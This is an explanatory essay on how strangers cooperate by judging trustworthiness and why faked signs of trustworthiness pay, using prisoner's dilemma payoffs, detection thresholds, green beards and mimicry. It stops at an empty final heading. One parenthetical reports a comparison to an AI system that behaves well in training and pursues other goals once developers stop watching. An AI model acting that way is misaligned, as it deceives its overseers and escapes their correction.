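# Faked signs of trustworthiness: why faking pays and whether cooperators can learn to spot it

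## How can strangers cooperate by judging each other's character?

Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and social scientists all study how strangers manage to cooperate. Two strangers who meet once and are unlikely to meet again can often both gain from an exchange, but either could gain more by cheating. Some theories hold that people solve this problem by judging character. Each person looks for signs of honesty in others, deals with those who show them and avoids the rest. But if certain looks or manners win trust, cheats have a reason to copy them, and honest people then need a way to tell real signs from faked ones.

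### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the problem through the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game that two players play once. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing what the other chooses. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but trade fits the game just as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Either of them would be happiest with two caps. To cooperate is to hand over one's cap, and to defect is to keep it. Let the payoffs to a player be these:

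| The player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 8 | P = 2 |

In every prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S, where the letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 8 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Game theorists say that defecting dominates, because it gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. Even a player who knew the partner would cooperate would do better to defect. Yet if both players defect, they get 2 each instead of the 5 each they would get by cooperating.

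The plain game is poorly suited to studying trust for the same reason. Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), in *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, cite the political scientist William Riker's complaint that if trusting means cooperating, the game makes trust irrational from the start, so nobody can use it to study when trust is sensible and when it is foolish.

The best-known solution is to repeat the game. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. A player who defects gains 3 in that round, getting 8 instead of 5, but loses 3 in every later round, getting 2 from mutual defection instead of 5 from mutual cooperation. If the chance of a further round is always at least one half, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Macy (1998), in *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, calls this effect the "shadow of the future", a phrase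 he takes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Biologists call the resulting exchange of favours direct reciprocity. According to Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), the most important condition for its evolution is that the same pairs meet often enough. Trust also has a role in such relationships, but Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, complain that models of them often fail to separate trust from cooperation.

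Reputation can also help sustain cooperation among people who meet only once, provided that others learn how they behaved. Internet auction sites are a common example. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2005), in *The Evolution of Trust and Reputation*, used simulations to test whether ratings alone could sustain cooperation between buyers and sellers there, with no outside enforcer. But a rating, like a long acquaintance, is a record of what a partner has done. Strangers who have no ratings, no mutual friends and no prospect of meeting again lack such a record, so they can rely only on what they observe of each other and, in many cases, on their freedom to refuse to deal.

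### The freedom to refuse

So suppose either player can refuse to play, in which case both receive a fixed exit payoff, E = 3. For example, Bill and Rose might meet on a train and agree to post each other their caps when they get home. A cheat posts an empty box. Two honest traders end up better off than if they had never made the agreement, while two cheats end up worse off, because each has paid for postage and waited a week for nothing. The exit payoff therefore lies between P and R.

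With the option to refuse, defecting is no longer always the best choice, since against a defector it yields 2 and refusing yields 3. Joining yields at least 5 with a partner who is sure to cooperate and at most 2 with one who is sure to defect, so every player, honest or not, wants to play with cooperators and avoid defectors.

A player is usually unsure what the partner will do, so let p be the probability that the partner will cooperate. A player who intends to cooperate expects 5p from joining, which exceeds 3 only if p is above 0.6. A player who intends to defect expects 8p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 3 if p is above one sixth. A defector can therefore expect to gain from joining a game with someone whom a cooperator ought to refuse. Orbell and colleagues make the same point with an exit payoff of zero and payoffs of 6, 2, −1 and −4 in place of T, R, P and S. At p = 0.6, their cooperator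 expects to lose 0.4 by playing, and their defector expects to gain 3.2. They call the expectation that a partner will cooperate "trust" and the decision to play "trusting behavior". Their example shows that trust need not lead to trusting behavior, since a person who intends to cooperate may think a stranger more likely to cooperate than not and still be right to decline.

Judging character is useful to both kinds of player only while the exit payoff, which a player gets for refusing to play, lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If refusing paid 9, nobody would play, however honest the other players were, and if it paid less than the sucker's payoff, everybody would play.

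The exit option does not explain why anyone cooperates. Once both players have joined, defecting still has a higher payoff than cooperating. Orbell and colleagues concede this in a footnote and say the choice to cooperate must come from something else, such as a social norm or an ethical constraint. The theories therefore assume that some people are cooperators, who will cooperate if they join a game, and others are defectors, who will not. They then compare how well the two types do.

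Suppose cooperators and defectors are equally common. If everyone plays with everyone, cooperators average 2.5 and defectors average 5. If everyone can tell the two apart without error, cooperators play only with one another. They get 5 in half of their meetings and the exit payoff of 3 in the rest, an average of 4, while defectors find no partners and get 3 every time. The payoffs and the people are the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy alone reverses the ranking.

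Orbell and colleagues ran the game in the laboratory, with and without the option to leave. Eighteen groups of six people played each version, and each person made one decision about each of the other five, with no discussion. Everyone had earned $20 beforehand and could lose it all or double it. When they had to play, subjects cooperated in roughly 42 to 52 percent of their choices, depending on the sex of the subject and of the partner. When they could opt out, those who stayed in cooperated in 52 to 59 percent. The study was about gender rather than this comparison, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people who intend to defect opting out more often than people who intend to cooperate.

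### Detection and projection

Detection means deciding whether to play by reading signs of the partner's intentions. A sign is anything observable in a partner that a player takes as evidence of trustworthiness, and parts of the literature speak of "telltale signs". It may be an expression, a way of speaking, or membership of some group. Popular beliefs about a group do not always serve as signs in practice. The subjects in the experiment by Orbell and colleagues expected women in general to cooperate more than men, yet the sex of a partner made no reliable difference to whether they agreed to play. (Women and men in fact cooperated at about the same rate.)

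Projection means deciding whether to play by assuming that the partner intends to do the same as oneself. Cooperators who project expect cooperation and join, while defectors who project expect defection and stay out. Projection is a naive way to pick out particular cheats, but people's own inclinations are evidence of how others in the same position are inclined. Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, argue that the habit has a Bayesian justification, as a way of updating beliefs on evidence.

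Detection and projection can both be at work in a single bargain. On the train, Rose notices that Bill mentions a stain on the lining of his cap before she has asked about its condition, and that he gives his address without hesitating. She is using detection when she takes these as signs of honesty and agrees to the swap. Bill hardly looks at Rose and relies on projection. He means to post his cap, so it does not occur to him that she might post an empty box, and he agrees as well. If Bill had been planning to cheat, he would have suspected the same of her and might have dropped the idea.

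How well a detector does depends on three quantities. The base rate, x, is the share of cooperators among possible partners. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the detector accepts a partner who is a cooperator, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that the detector accepts a partner who is a defector. The share of cooperators among the people whom the detector accepts is then

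hx / (hx + f(1 − x)).

Suppose Rose, who always cooperates, considers 100 strangers, 50 of them cooperators. She accepts 40 of the cooperators and 10 of the defectors, so x = 0.5, h = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Cooperators make up 40 of the 50 people she accepts, a share of 0.8. If all 50 agree to play, she does well, since a cooperator needs a share above 0.6. If she couldn't read signs, the share would be 0.5 and she shouldn't play.

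Suppose 20 of the 40 defectors Rose turned away now start mentioning stains on their caps. They become fakers, meaning defectors who display a sign of trustworthiness. Rose still accepts 40 of the 50 cooperators, so her hit rate is unchanged, but she now accepts 30 of the 50 defectors, which raises f to 0.6. Cooperators make up 40 of the 70 people she accepts, or about 0.57. That is below the share she needs, so she would do better to refuse everyone, including the 40 cooperators she judged correctly.

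### Where the ideas came from

The philosopher David Gauthier gave an early and influential account of detection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximizers, who make whichever choice benefits them most at the moment and so defect, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with those who can be expected to cooperate in return and defect against the rest. The second disposition is advantageous only if people can tell which kind they are dealing with. Gauthier called agents "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. Nobody believes that people are transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they often predict one another successfully, which suggests that they are at least "translucent". Gauthier's agents play the ordinary game, so a constrained maximizer who spots a cheat defects and gets 2, whereas an exit option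 would let the same person leave and get 3.

Translucent agents can misjudge each other, so a constrained maximizer will sometimes cooperate with someone who then defects. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) revised the argument to allow for such accidental exploitation and still found it inadequate. In his view, it may hold only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population in which everyone chooses their disposition rationally. This is a serious objection to a theory of rational choice, but a weaker one to theories in which evolution or learning, rather than choice, determines which dispositions spread.

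The economist Robert Frank took that second route and proposed a mechanism by which intentions might show. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with blushing. A blush can give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes helps when a deal requires trust. Frank was interested in situations where people need to commit to an action that will look unattractive later. Posting the cap is one of these, since by then the other person is committed too. People with a conscience will go through with it, and the emotions that come with a conscience let others see this beforehand. Frank's book *Passions within Reason* (1988) extended the account to emotions such as sympathy and vengeance and added scrutiny, the effort or cost of judging a partner before deciding whether to play.

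In 1991, Orbell and Dawes asked whether cooperators could come out ahead even if nobody could recognise a cooperator. In their model, players project, expecting others to act as they would themselves. Cooperators therefore offer to play more often than defectors do, and other cooperators are the most likely to accept. Under certain conditions, projection alone gives cooperators the higher expected payoff. They did not claim that it could also start cooperation, which needed what they called an "initial kick" from some other mechanism.

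The sociologists Michael Macy and John Skvoretz (1998), in *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation between Strangers*, observe that both detection and projection can give cooperators an advantage once there is an option to exit. But earlier work had not shown how such strategies could evolve from a random start, or how they could recover from an invasion by aggressive strategies that feign trustworthiness. Macy and Skvoretz studied both questions with a computer simulation of strangers who must learn what each other's signs mean. The payoffs above show why recovering from an invasion of fakers is hard. A few fakers who enter a population of trusting cooperators collect 8 from each exchange, where the cooperators had been collecting 5. If people imitate successful strategies, or if success leads to more offspring, the fakers' numbers grow for as long as the sign they copy still wins trust.

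## How accurate must the judgement be for cooperators to come out ahead?

Rose gained from trading with strangers when her false acceptance rate was 0.2, but not after fakers raised it to 0.6. She breaks even somewhere between those two rates. To find where, we have to count the games that actually take place. In the earlier example, everyone Rose accepted agreed to trade with her. But honest strangers judge Rose too, and some will wrongly turn her down.

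### What each type earns

Suppose all cooperators use detection, with the same hit rate h and the same false acceptance rate f. Defectors don't judge anyone and enter every game anyone offers them. We measure payoffs relative to the exit payoff E, so a player who stays out scores zero.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x. The game goes ahead only if each accepts the other, and each does so with probability h, so the probability that both do is h². With a hit rate of 0.9, only 81 of every 100 meetings between honest people lead to a game. Each of those games pays a cooperator R − E more than staying out. With probability 1 − x the partner is a defector, who is always willing, so only the cooperator's own mistake matters. She accepts him with probability f and loses E − S. Her average gain over staying out is therefore

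x·h²·(R − E) − (1 − x)·f·(E − S).

A defector meets a cooperator with probability x, gets into the game only if the cooperator misjudges him, which has probability f, and then gains T − E. With probability 1 − x he meets another defector. Neither is choosy, so they play, and each loses E − P. His average gain is

x·f·(T − E) − (1 − x)·(E − P).

Squaring the hit rate h assumes that the two judgements are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, model a conversation in which each player learns the other's strategy with probability p. The probability that both learn it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the two events. They assume that ρ is zero or positive because a conversation that reveals one player's strategy should also help to reveal the other's. If the same holds for hit rates, a rate of 0.9 leads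 to a game in 81 to 90 percent of honest meetings. Their players sometimes learn nothing but never learn anything false, so the model has no counterpart to f.

### How much error cooperators can afford

This example reuses the payoffs from the caps example (T = 8, R = 5, E = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and assumes that half of all strangers are cooperators and the hit rate is 0.9. All these figures are invented for illustration. If f is 0.1, a cooperator gains 0.5 × 0.81 × 2 from other cooperators and loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 to defectors, ending up 0.66 better off than by staying out. A defector gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 from cooperators and loses 0.5 × 1 with other defectors, ending up 0.25 worse off than by staying out.

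As f rises, cooperators lose more and defectors gain more. Cooperators do better than defectors only while

f < [x·h²·(R − E) + (1 − x)·(E − P)] / [x·(T − E) + (1 − x)·(E − S)],

which in the example is about 0.33. They do better than they would by refusing everybody only while

f < x·h²·(R − E) / [(1 − x)·(E − S)],

which is 0.54. Between the two limits, honest people still gain from trading with strangers, but cheats gain more, and that is already enough for cheating to spread.

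The share of cooperators affects the two limits very differently. For a hit rate of 0.9 they are:

| Share of cooperators (x) | Playing beats exit while f is below | Cooperators beat defectors while f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | no limit | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | no limit | 0.32 |

When cooperators are rare, a cooperator needs to be very accurate to gain anything from playing. Once cooperators make up about 65 percent of the population, she gains on average even if she accepts every cheat she meets. The limit in the last column hardly changes, but only because of the payoffs chosen. With an exit payoff of 4 instead of 3, it would fall from nearly 0.5 when cooperators are rare to about 0.2 when almost everyone is a cooperator. Cooperators come out ahead in the full sense only if f is below both limits. In the table, the first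 limit is lower until cooperators make up about 38 percent of the population, and the second is lower after that.

Rose's numbers fit the pattern. If every cooperator judged as she did at first, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, cooperators would gain 0.34 and defectors would break even. Once the 20 defectors started faking, cooperators would lose 0.26 and defectors would gain 1.

Cooperators can judge better than chance and still earn less than defectors, because judging better than chance requires only that h be larger than f. With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false acceptance rate of 0.4, cooperators in the example lose 0.24 and defectors gain 0.5. In Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher's *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), subjects predicted one another's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, yet the selfish ones earned more than the conditional cooperators. (A "green beard" is biologists'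 term for a visible mark by which altruists could recognise each other.) Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour the selfish. Frank (2005) replied in the same issue with *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* He accepts, at least in general terms, that payoffs are the test, since he allows theorists to credit people with additional tastes, such as a conscience, only if those tastes plausibly do not hold them back in competition for resources.

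The formulas favour cooperators by assuming that defectors play even when they would do better to stay out. At f = 0.1, ten of every eleven people willing to play with a defector are defectors themselves, and his payoff is −0.25. Staying out would raise it to zero, still well short of the cooperators' 0.66. A defector who can recognise and avoid other defectors is a greater threat, because he still gains from cooperators who misjudge him but no longer loses by playing with other defectors. Against such defectors, the cooperators in the example stay ahead only while f is below about 0.2.

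### Where to draw the line

So far we have treated h and f as given, but in practice they are linked, because signs come in degrees and a detector has to decide how much of a sign is enough. Suppose Rose scores each stranger for openness, based on how readily they answer and what they volunteer. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for cooperators and 0 for defectors. The curves overlap, so a shy but honest stranger and a smooth cheat may both score 1, and Rose can't tell them apart by their scores.

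She can only choose a threshold and accept everyone who scores above it. The hit rate is the share of cooperators who score above the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the share of defectors who do. The results below assume that half of all strangers are honest and that every cooperator uses the same threshold.

| Threshold | h | f | Cooperator's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
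| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.44 |

At a threshold of 0, cooperators rarely reject each other, but they also accept half of the defectors, who earn far more than the cooperators do. At a threshold of 2, they accept almost no defectors, but three quarters of the possible exchanges between cooperators never happen, because each must pass the other's threshold. The best of the five thresholds is in the middle, though it would be higher if cooperators were scarcer. When only a quarter of strangers are cooperators, a threshold of 1 leaves them no better off than staying out, while 1.5 still gives them a small gain of 0.09.

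Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a detector needs a sign that separates the curves more widely. Defectors who copy the sign bring the curves closer together, which raises f at every threshold.

Cooperators also have a reason to be stricter than is good for them as a group. When Rose refuses an honest stranger, the stranger also loses the exchange, but Rose has no reason to count that loss. If each cooperator picks the threshold that suits her best, given what the others do, they all end up at about 1.35 and gain 0.42 each. If they agreed on a threshold just below 1, they would gain 0.47 each.

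### When scrutiny has a price

A cooperator may decide that scrutiny is not worth the trouble. Frank's account of how honest and dishonest people come to coexist depends on this possibility. His model works without an exit payoff. Cooperators who scrutinize potential partners find one another and pair up, while those who don't pair with whomever they meet.

In the example usually given for the model, each player gets a payoff of 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Scrutinising a partner lowers a player's payoff by 1 and never fails. A cooperator who scrutinises is sure of an honest partner and ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't scrutinise expects 4x, where x is again the share of cooperators. Cooperators therefore do better by scrutinising only if x is below 0.75.

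Suppose that defectors are rare, so that x is above 0.75. Cooperators stop checking, and defectors are as likely as anyone else to be paired with a cooperator. Defectors expect 6x + 2(1 − x), or 4x + 2, which is always 2 more than an unsuspecting cooperator gets, so they multiply. Once they make up more than a quarter of the population, cooperators gain by checking again. Defectors can then pair only with each other and get 2, while cooperators get 3, so the share of cooperators recovers. The population settles at 75 percent cooperators and 25 percent defectors.

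The mix of cooperators and defectors depends on the cost of scrutiny. If scrutiny cost 0.5, cooperators would start checking as soon as their share fell below 87.5 percent, and if it cost nothing, defectors would disappear. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's argument, illustrates the costless case by imagining that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead and so can deal only with other defectors. If scrutiny cost 2 or more, cooperators who used it would do no better than defectors dealing with one another, and it could no longer protect them.

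*Passions within Reason*, as *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports it, argues that evolution will produce more scrutiny when meeting a cheat does more harm. In the example, if the payoff from being cheated were −4 instead of 0, cooperators would begin to check when their share of the population fell below 87.5 percent, so fewer defectors would survive.

Cooperators who sometimes misjudge strangers may stop judging them, even if judging takes no effort. In the game with the caps, a cooperator with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 mistakenly turns away one honest stranger in ten. If she accepted everyone, she would regain those exchanges, but more of the defectors would cheat her. Once more than about 94 percent of strangers are honest, she does better by accepting everyone, and the few remaining defectors can then cheat her unchecked.

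The economist Joseph Harrington published a comment on Frank's model in 1989, and Frank replied the same year. The model still has critics and defenders. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends it by separating Frank's claim about the emotions that govern behaviour, and the visible marks that go with them, from his evolutionary model of how behaviour affects fitness. The arithmetic above belongs to the evolutionary model, and it could be sound even if blushing turned out to be a poor guide to honesty.

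It would be hard to tell whether a real population is near such a mixture, because nobody counts the fakers who succeed. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) gives the example of teenagers who buy alcohol with fake identity cards. We may know how many people are aged 15 to 20 and how many of them shops have caught, but not how many carry a fake card. Few arrests could mean that few people fake or that few shops check.

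Beraldo and Sugden, in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, model anonymous players who cannot judge one another at all but are free not to take part. This freedom limits how common cheating can become, so cooperation persists in equilibrium. But the result depends on an assumption that the caps example lacks, that the payoff to mutual cooperation varies at random and is sometimes higher than the payoff to cheating a cooperator.

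### Why there is always something to look for

Frank's model starts with both honest and dishonest people, so scrutiny can help tell them apart. If everybody were equally trustworthy, scrutiny would be wasted effort. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, asked whether scrutiny could itself maintain the differences in trustworthiness that make it worthwhile.

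In their game, a first player decides whether to trust a second. If the first player refuses, both get an exit payoff s. If the first player accepts and the second cooperates, both get r, which is larger than s. If the second defects, he gets 1, which is larger still, and the first gets nothing. Each second player inherits a probability p of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1. First players may accept everyone, reject everyone, or give up c of their payoff to see n of the partner's past decisions and accept only if the partner cooperated in at least k of them.

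The number k is an acceptance threshold, with the same trade-off as Rose's. Suppose a first player sees two past decisions. If she requires only one to be honest, she accepts 99 percent of partners who cooperate nine times in ten, but also 51 percent of those who cooperate three times in ten. If she requires both to be honest, the figures fall to 81 and 9 percent. Past decisions are not signs of character, but McNamara and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds for any costly information, and they give reading facial expressions as an example.

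When the average p equals s/r, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone give the first player the same payoff. Looking at one past decision then does better than either if and only if the variance of p exceeds c/r. With s = 0.3, r = 0.6 and c = 0.005, the average is 0.5 and the variance has to exceed about 0.008, a standard deviation of about 0.09. So when the cost of looking is low, quite small differences between people are enough. If half of the second players always cooperated and half never did, the variance would be 0.25, and looking would be worth a cost of up to 0.15, half the exit payoff.

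In the simulations, what kept second players different from one another depended on how many of their past decisions first players could see. When first players could see none, the most common value of p among second players was zero, even with a high rate of mutation. When they could see one, looking became worthwhile only if mutation kept producing enough variety. When they could see two or more, selection itself could maintain the differences. Second players do best by never cooperating if first players accept everyone, but if first players look first, they do best by cooperating often enough to have a good chance of passing and cheating the rest of the time. Where both kinds of first player are common, second players can split into a group of consistent cheats and a group who are fairly, but not perfectly, trustworthy. This split makes it worthwhile for first players to keep looking,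 which in turn maintains the split.

In other runs the population kept cycling and never settled. While most second players were trustworthy, first players who accepted everyone became more common, which made trustworthiness decline. First players who rejected everyone then increased, and trustworthiness eventually recovered. Frank described a similar lapse of scrutiny, but in his account the population settles.

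These results support Frank's conclusion without assuming from the start that the two types exist, as he had to, because both emerge from the model. However, stable two-group populations arose for only some combinations of payoffs, costs and mutation rates, though they became more common as n rose from 2 to 4. McNamara and colleagues also concede that n should depend on how many first players accept a partner without looking at past decisions, since a partner whom nobody trusts has none to show.

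### Trust as looking less

In Frank's model, defectors spread when cooperators stop checking their partners. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, treat trust as checking less, and they find that it can make cooperation more common. Their players meet repeatedly, for an expected 50 rounds in most of the simulations, so the model does not describe strangers who meet once. But players in both models must choose between giving up some payoff to check a partner and risking being cheated.

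The best-known strategy for repeated games is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. To copy a move one has to know what it was, and Perret and colleagues charge for finding out. A buyer, for example, may need time to tell whether the goods a seller sent are genuine. Their trusting strategy plays tit-for-tat and checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set margin, usually three. After that it simply cooperates and checks only now and then, typically with a probability of one in four per round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good. The simulations also include a strategy designed to exploit this one, which cooperates until it has won the partner's trust and then defects in every round. (Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues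 other goals once its developers stop watching closely.)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy did best when the cost of checking was moderate. Adding this strategy and the one that exploits it to the population raised cooperation at every monitoring cost tested, although players who always defect became the most common type when the cost was very high. Trust also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake. A tit-for-tat player notices every mistake and retaliates, so a single error can end cooperation between two well-meaning players. A player who checks one round in four misses most mistakes and does better as a result. The gain in cooperation was largest when players made errors in 2 or 3 percent of their moves.

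When Perret and colleagues reduced the probability that a trusting player checks on a partner from one in four to one in 25, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, though it rose in games where cheating is less tempting. Their payoff formula suggests why it fell. In a game of 50 rounds, a partner who starts cheating once he is trusted gets away with it for about 4 rounds on average at the higher rate of checking and about 21 at the lower. Perret and colleagues fixed these rates in advance, so the simulations don't show whether players would evolve to check often enough.

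## Why does a trusted sign favour those who fake it?

When Rose accepts an honest stranger, he gains R − E, which is 2 in the caps example. When she accepts a cheat, he gains T − E, which is 5. Her trust is worth more to the cheat, so he has the stronger reason to look trustworthy. The same holds in every game of this kind, because T is always larger than R. Raising the exit payoff, E, doesn't change the difference of 3. If E were 4, Rose's trust would be worth 1 to the honest stranger and 4 to the cheat.

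### What a sign is worth

How much a sign is worth depends on how far it changes other people's decisions. Suppose half of all strangers are cooperators, and they judge one another by a single sign, such as mentioning a stain before anyone asks. They accept 90 percent of the people who show the sign and 10 percent of the people who don't. A defector who starts to show it raises his chance of acceptance by 0.8 whenever he meets a cooperator, which happens in half of his meetings. Per meeting, the sign is worth

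0.5 × 0.8 × (T − E) = 2.0

to him. An honest cooperator's chance of acceptance also rises by 0.8, but she has to accept her partner as well before they can trade, and she does that with a probability of 0.9. To her the sign is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (R − E) = 0.72.

The sign makes no difference to a faker or an honest person when they meet defectors, who play with anyone. So the faker gains nearly three times as much from it as the honest person does. A defector without the sign ends up 0.25 worse off than by staying out, so the first one to copy it ends up 1.75 better off.

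The reward for faking the sign grows as people trust it more. In the table below, cooperators always accept 10 percent of the people who lack the sign, and only their response to people who show it varies.

| Acceptance of people who show the sign | Worth to an honest cooperator | Worth to a faker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 2.0 |

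The more cooperators trust a sign, the more a defector gains by faking it. Cooperators can respond by trusting the sign less, but this hurts them more than it hurts the faker, because an honest exchange requires both people to accept each other, while a faker only needs his victim to accept him. If cooperators lower their probability of accepting someone who shows the sign from 0.9 to 0.5, the faker loses half of what the sign was worth to him, while an honest cooperator loses more than two thirds.

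### Green beards and false beards

Evolutionary biologists ran into the same problem with genes. In 1964 William Hamilton described a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, enables them to recognise the mark in others, and makes them help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later imagined the mark as a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. Carriers would help one another even if they were strangers with no recent common ancestor, and the gene would spread.

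The three greenbeard effects occur together only because one gene, or a few neighbouring ones, happens to produce them all. A mutation can therefore produce the beard without the help. Its carriers receive help from every true greenbeard they meet and give none in return, so they leave more offspring than the helpers do.

Likewise, someone can follow only part of a rule of conduct. The rule "Mention the stain on your cap, look out for others who mention theirs, and deal honestly with them" is a green beard for traders. A cheat mentions the stain on his own cap but doesn't deal honestly with others who mention theirs.

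Many biologists doubted that green beards existed, but researchers have since found several, mostly in simple organisms. One of them suggests how a green beard can resist faking. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a gene called csA produces a protein that makes cells stick together, which lets them form the stalked body that releases the mould's spores. When researchers mixed ordinary cells with cells that lacked a working copy of the gene, the ordinary cells produced 82 percent of the spores. Sticking is both the mark and the help, so a cell can hardly offer one without the other. Bill could do something similar by handing over his cap on the train instead of promising to post it. Rose would then have no sign to interpret, but Bill would have to trust her to post hers.

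*Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) compares cooperation between kin with cooperation between unrelated individuals. Cooperation can evolve about as easily in either case, provided that cooperators can find one another. To do this, they must infer something hidden, either shared genes or shared intentions. Animals have dependable cues to kinship, since a mother is present at the birth of her young and siblings grow up together. They have no such cues to intentions, which individuals can conceal or fake. The article suggests that this is why cooperation between non-relatives is so much rarer in nature.

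### How fakers wear out a sign

Fakers depend on honest people to keep the sign worth trusting, and they make it less reliable as their numbers grow. In the example, cooperators wrongly accept 10 percent of defectors when none of them fakes the sign. That rate rises by 8 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of defectors who fake it. If faking doesn't reduce their payoff, defectors do as well on average as cooperators once about 28 percent of defectors fake. Once 55 percent do, a cooperator would be better off refusing everyone. If only a quarter of strangers are cooperators, she reaches that point when just 10 percent of defectors fake.

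Something similar happens in Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species copies the warning colours of a dangerous one. Predators that have learnt to avoid the dangerous species avoid the mimic too. If mimics become too common, predators learn that the colours often don't mean danger, and the protection fails for both species. Mimics therefore tend to be less numerous than the animals they copy. The copy doesn't have to be exact. In tests with a harmless snake that resembles the venomous coral snake, the proportions of the colours affected whether predators were deceived, but the order of the rings did not.

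The comparison between mimics and fakers fails when the stakes are high. A predator that can't tell whether a snake is deadly does best to leave it alone, which protects the mimic. Rose, if she can't tell whether a stranger is trustworthy, does best to refuse, so a faker gains nothing. A warning sign can therefore support more mimics when the animal they copy is more dangerous, whereas a sign of trustworthiness can support fewer fakers when each of them does more harm.

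If people can check a sign, the number of fakers may not even depend on how much they gain. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* models the amount of faking and the effort people put into detection as depending on each other. Suppose Rose can check whether a person who shows the sign is genuine, which lowers her payoff by 0.3, and a check always exposes a faker, who then ends up worse off than if he had not tried. Accepting a faker lowers her payoff by 3, so checking is worthwhile once more than one in ten of the people who show the sign are fakers. As in Frank's model, cheating spreads when fakers are rarer than that and declines when they are more common. If T rose from 8 to 13, a successful faker would gain twice as much, but Rose's break-even point would still be one in ten. She would just have to check more often to keep fakers at that level.

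The equilibrium rate of mimicry therefore depends on how much its targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics stand to gain. According to the paper, if detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be quite rare even when the stakes are as high as genocide. But this result holds only if the targets can check something besides the sign. If Rose can observe only the sign, she can limit faking only by trusting it less.

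People seem to look harder for cheats when cheating would pay. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* summarises an experiment in which subjects read about volunteers who were assigning children to better and worse school districts. The subjects had to pick the cards that could show whether a volunteer had broken the rules. They picked correctly about 20 percentage points more often if the volunteer could benefit his or her own child by cheating. Their success fell by about as much if the children appeared only as code numbers, so that volunteers couldn't favour anyone. The experiment shows that people attend to motives, but it was a reasoning task on paper and didn't test whether they can spot someone faking innocence.

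### Signs that are hard to fake

The main reply to this argument is that some signs are hard to fake. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, call the best-known version the Frank-Hirshleifer model, after Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In this model, the emotions Frank described, such as sympathy, show in the face, voice and posture largely without the person's control. A defector who doesn't feel sympathy won't show it naturally, and will fake it badly if he tries, so observers can use these displays to find people who will cooperate.

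An emotional sign improves on the green beard because the same feeling produces both the sign and the help. Rose's warmth towards Bill softens her voice and also makes her post the cap. A false greenbeard needs only a mutation that separates two effects of a gene, whereas someone faking an emotion has to produce at will, and at the right moment, what honest people show without effort.

The argument requires that defectors find it hard both to fake signs of trustworthiness and to hide signs of untrustworthiness. A defector may give himself away by showing contempt or unease, and hiding these is as much a deception as faking a smile.

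People can also give off a sign before they have any reason to fake it. In *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014), subjects decided how much money to share with someone who had no say. They did not know that a game of trust would follow, or that their partners in it would learn how generous they had been. Once they knew, they could make another such decision, which their partners would see along with the first. Subjects who had been either miserly or generous the first time tended not to. Those in between were the most likely to do so, many of them so that partners would not mistake them for misers. The misers had the most to hide, but a show of generosity was of little use to them while partners could still see their first choice.

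### What a sign must cost

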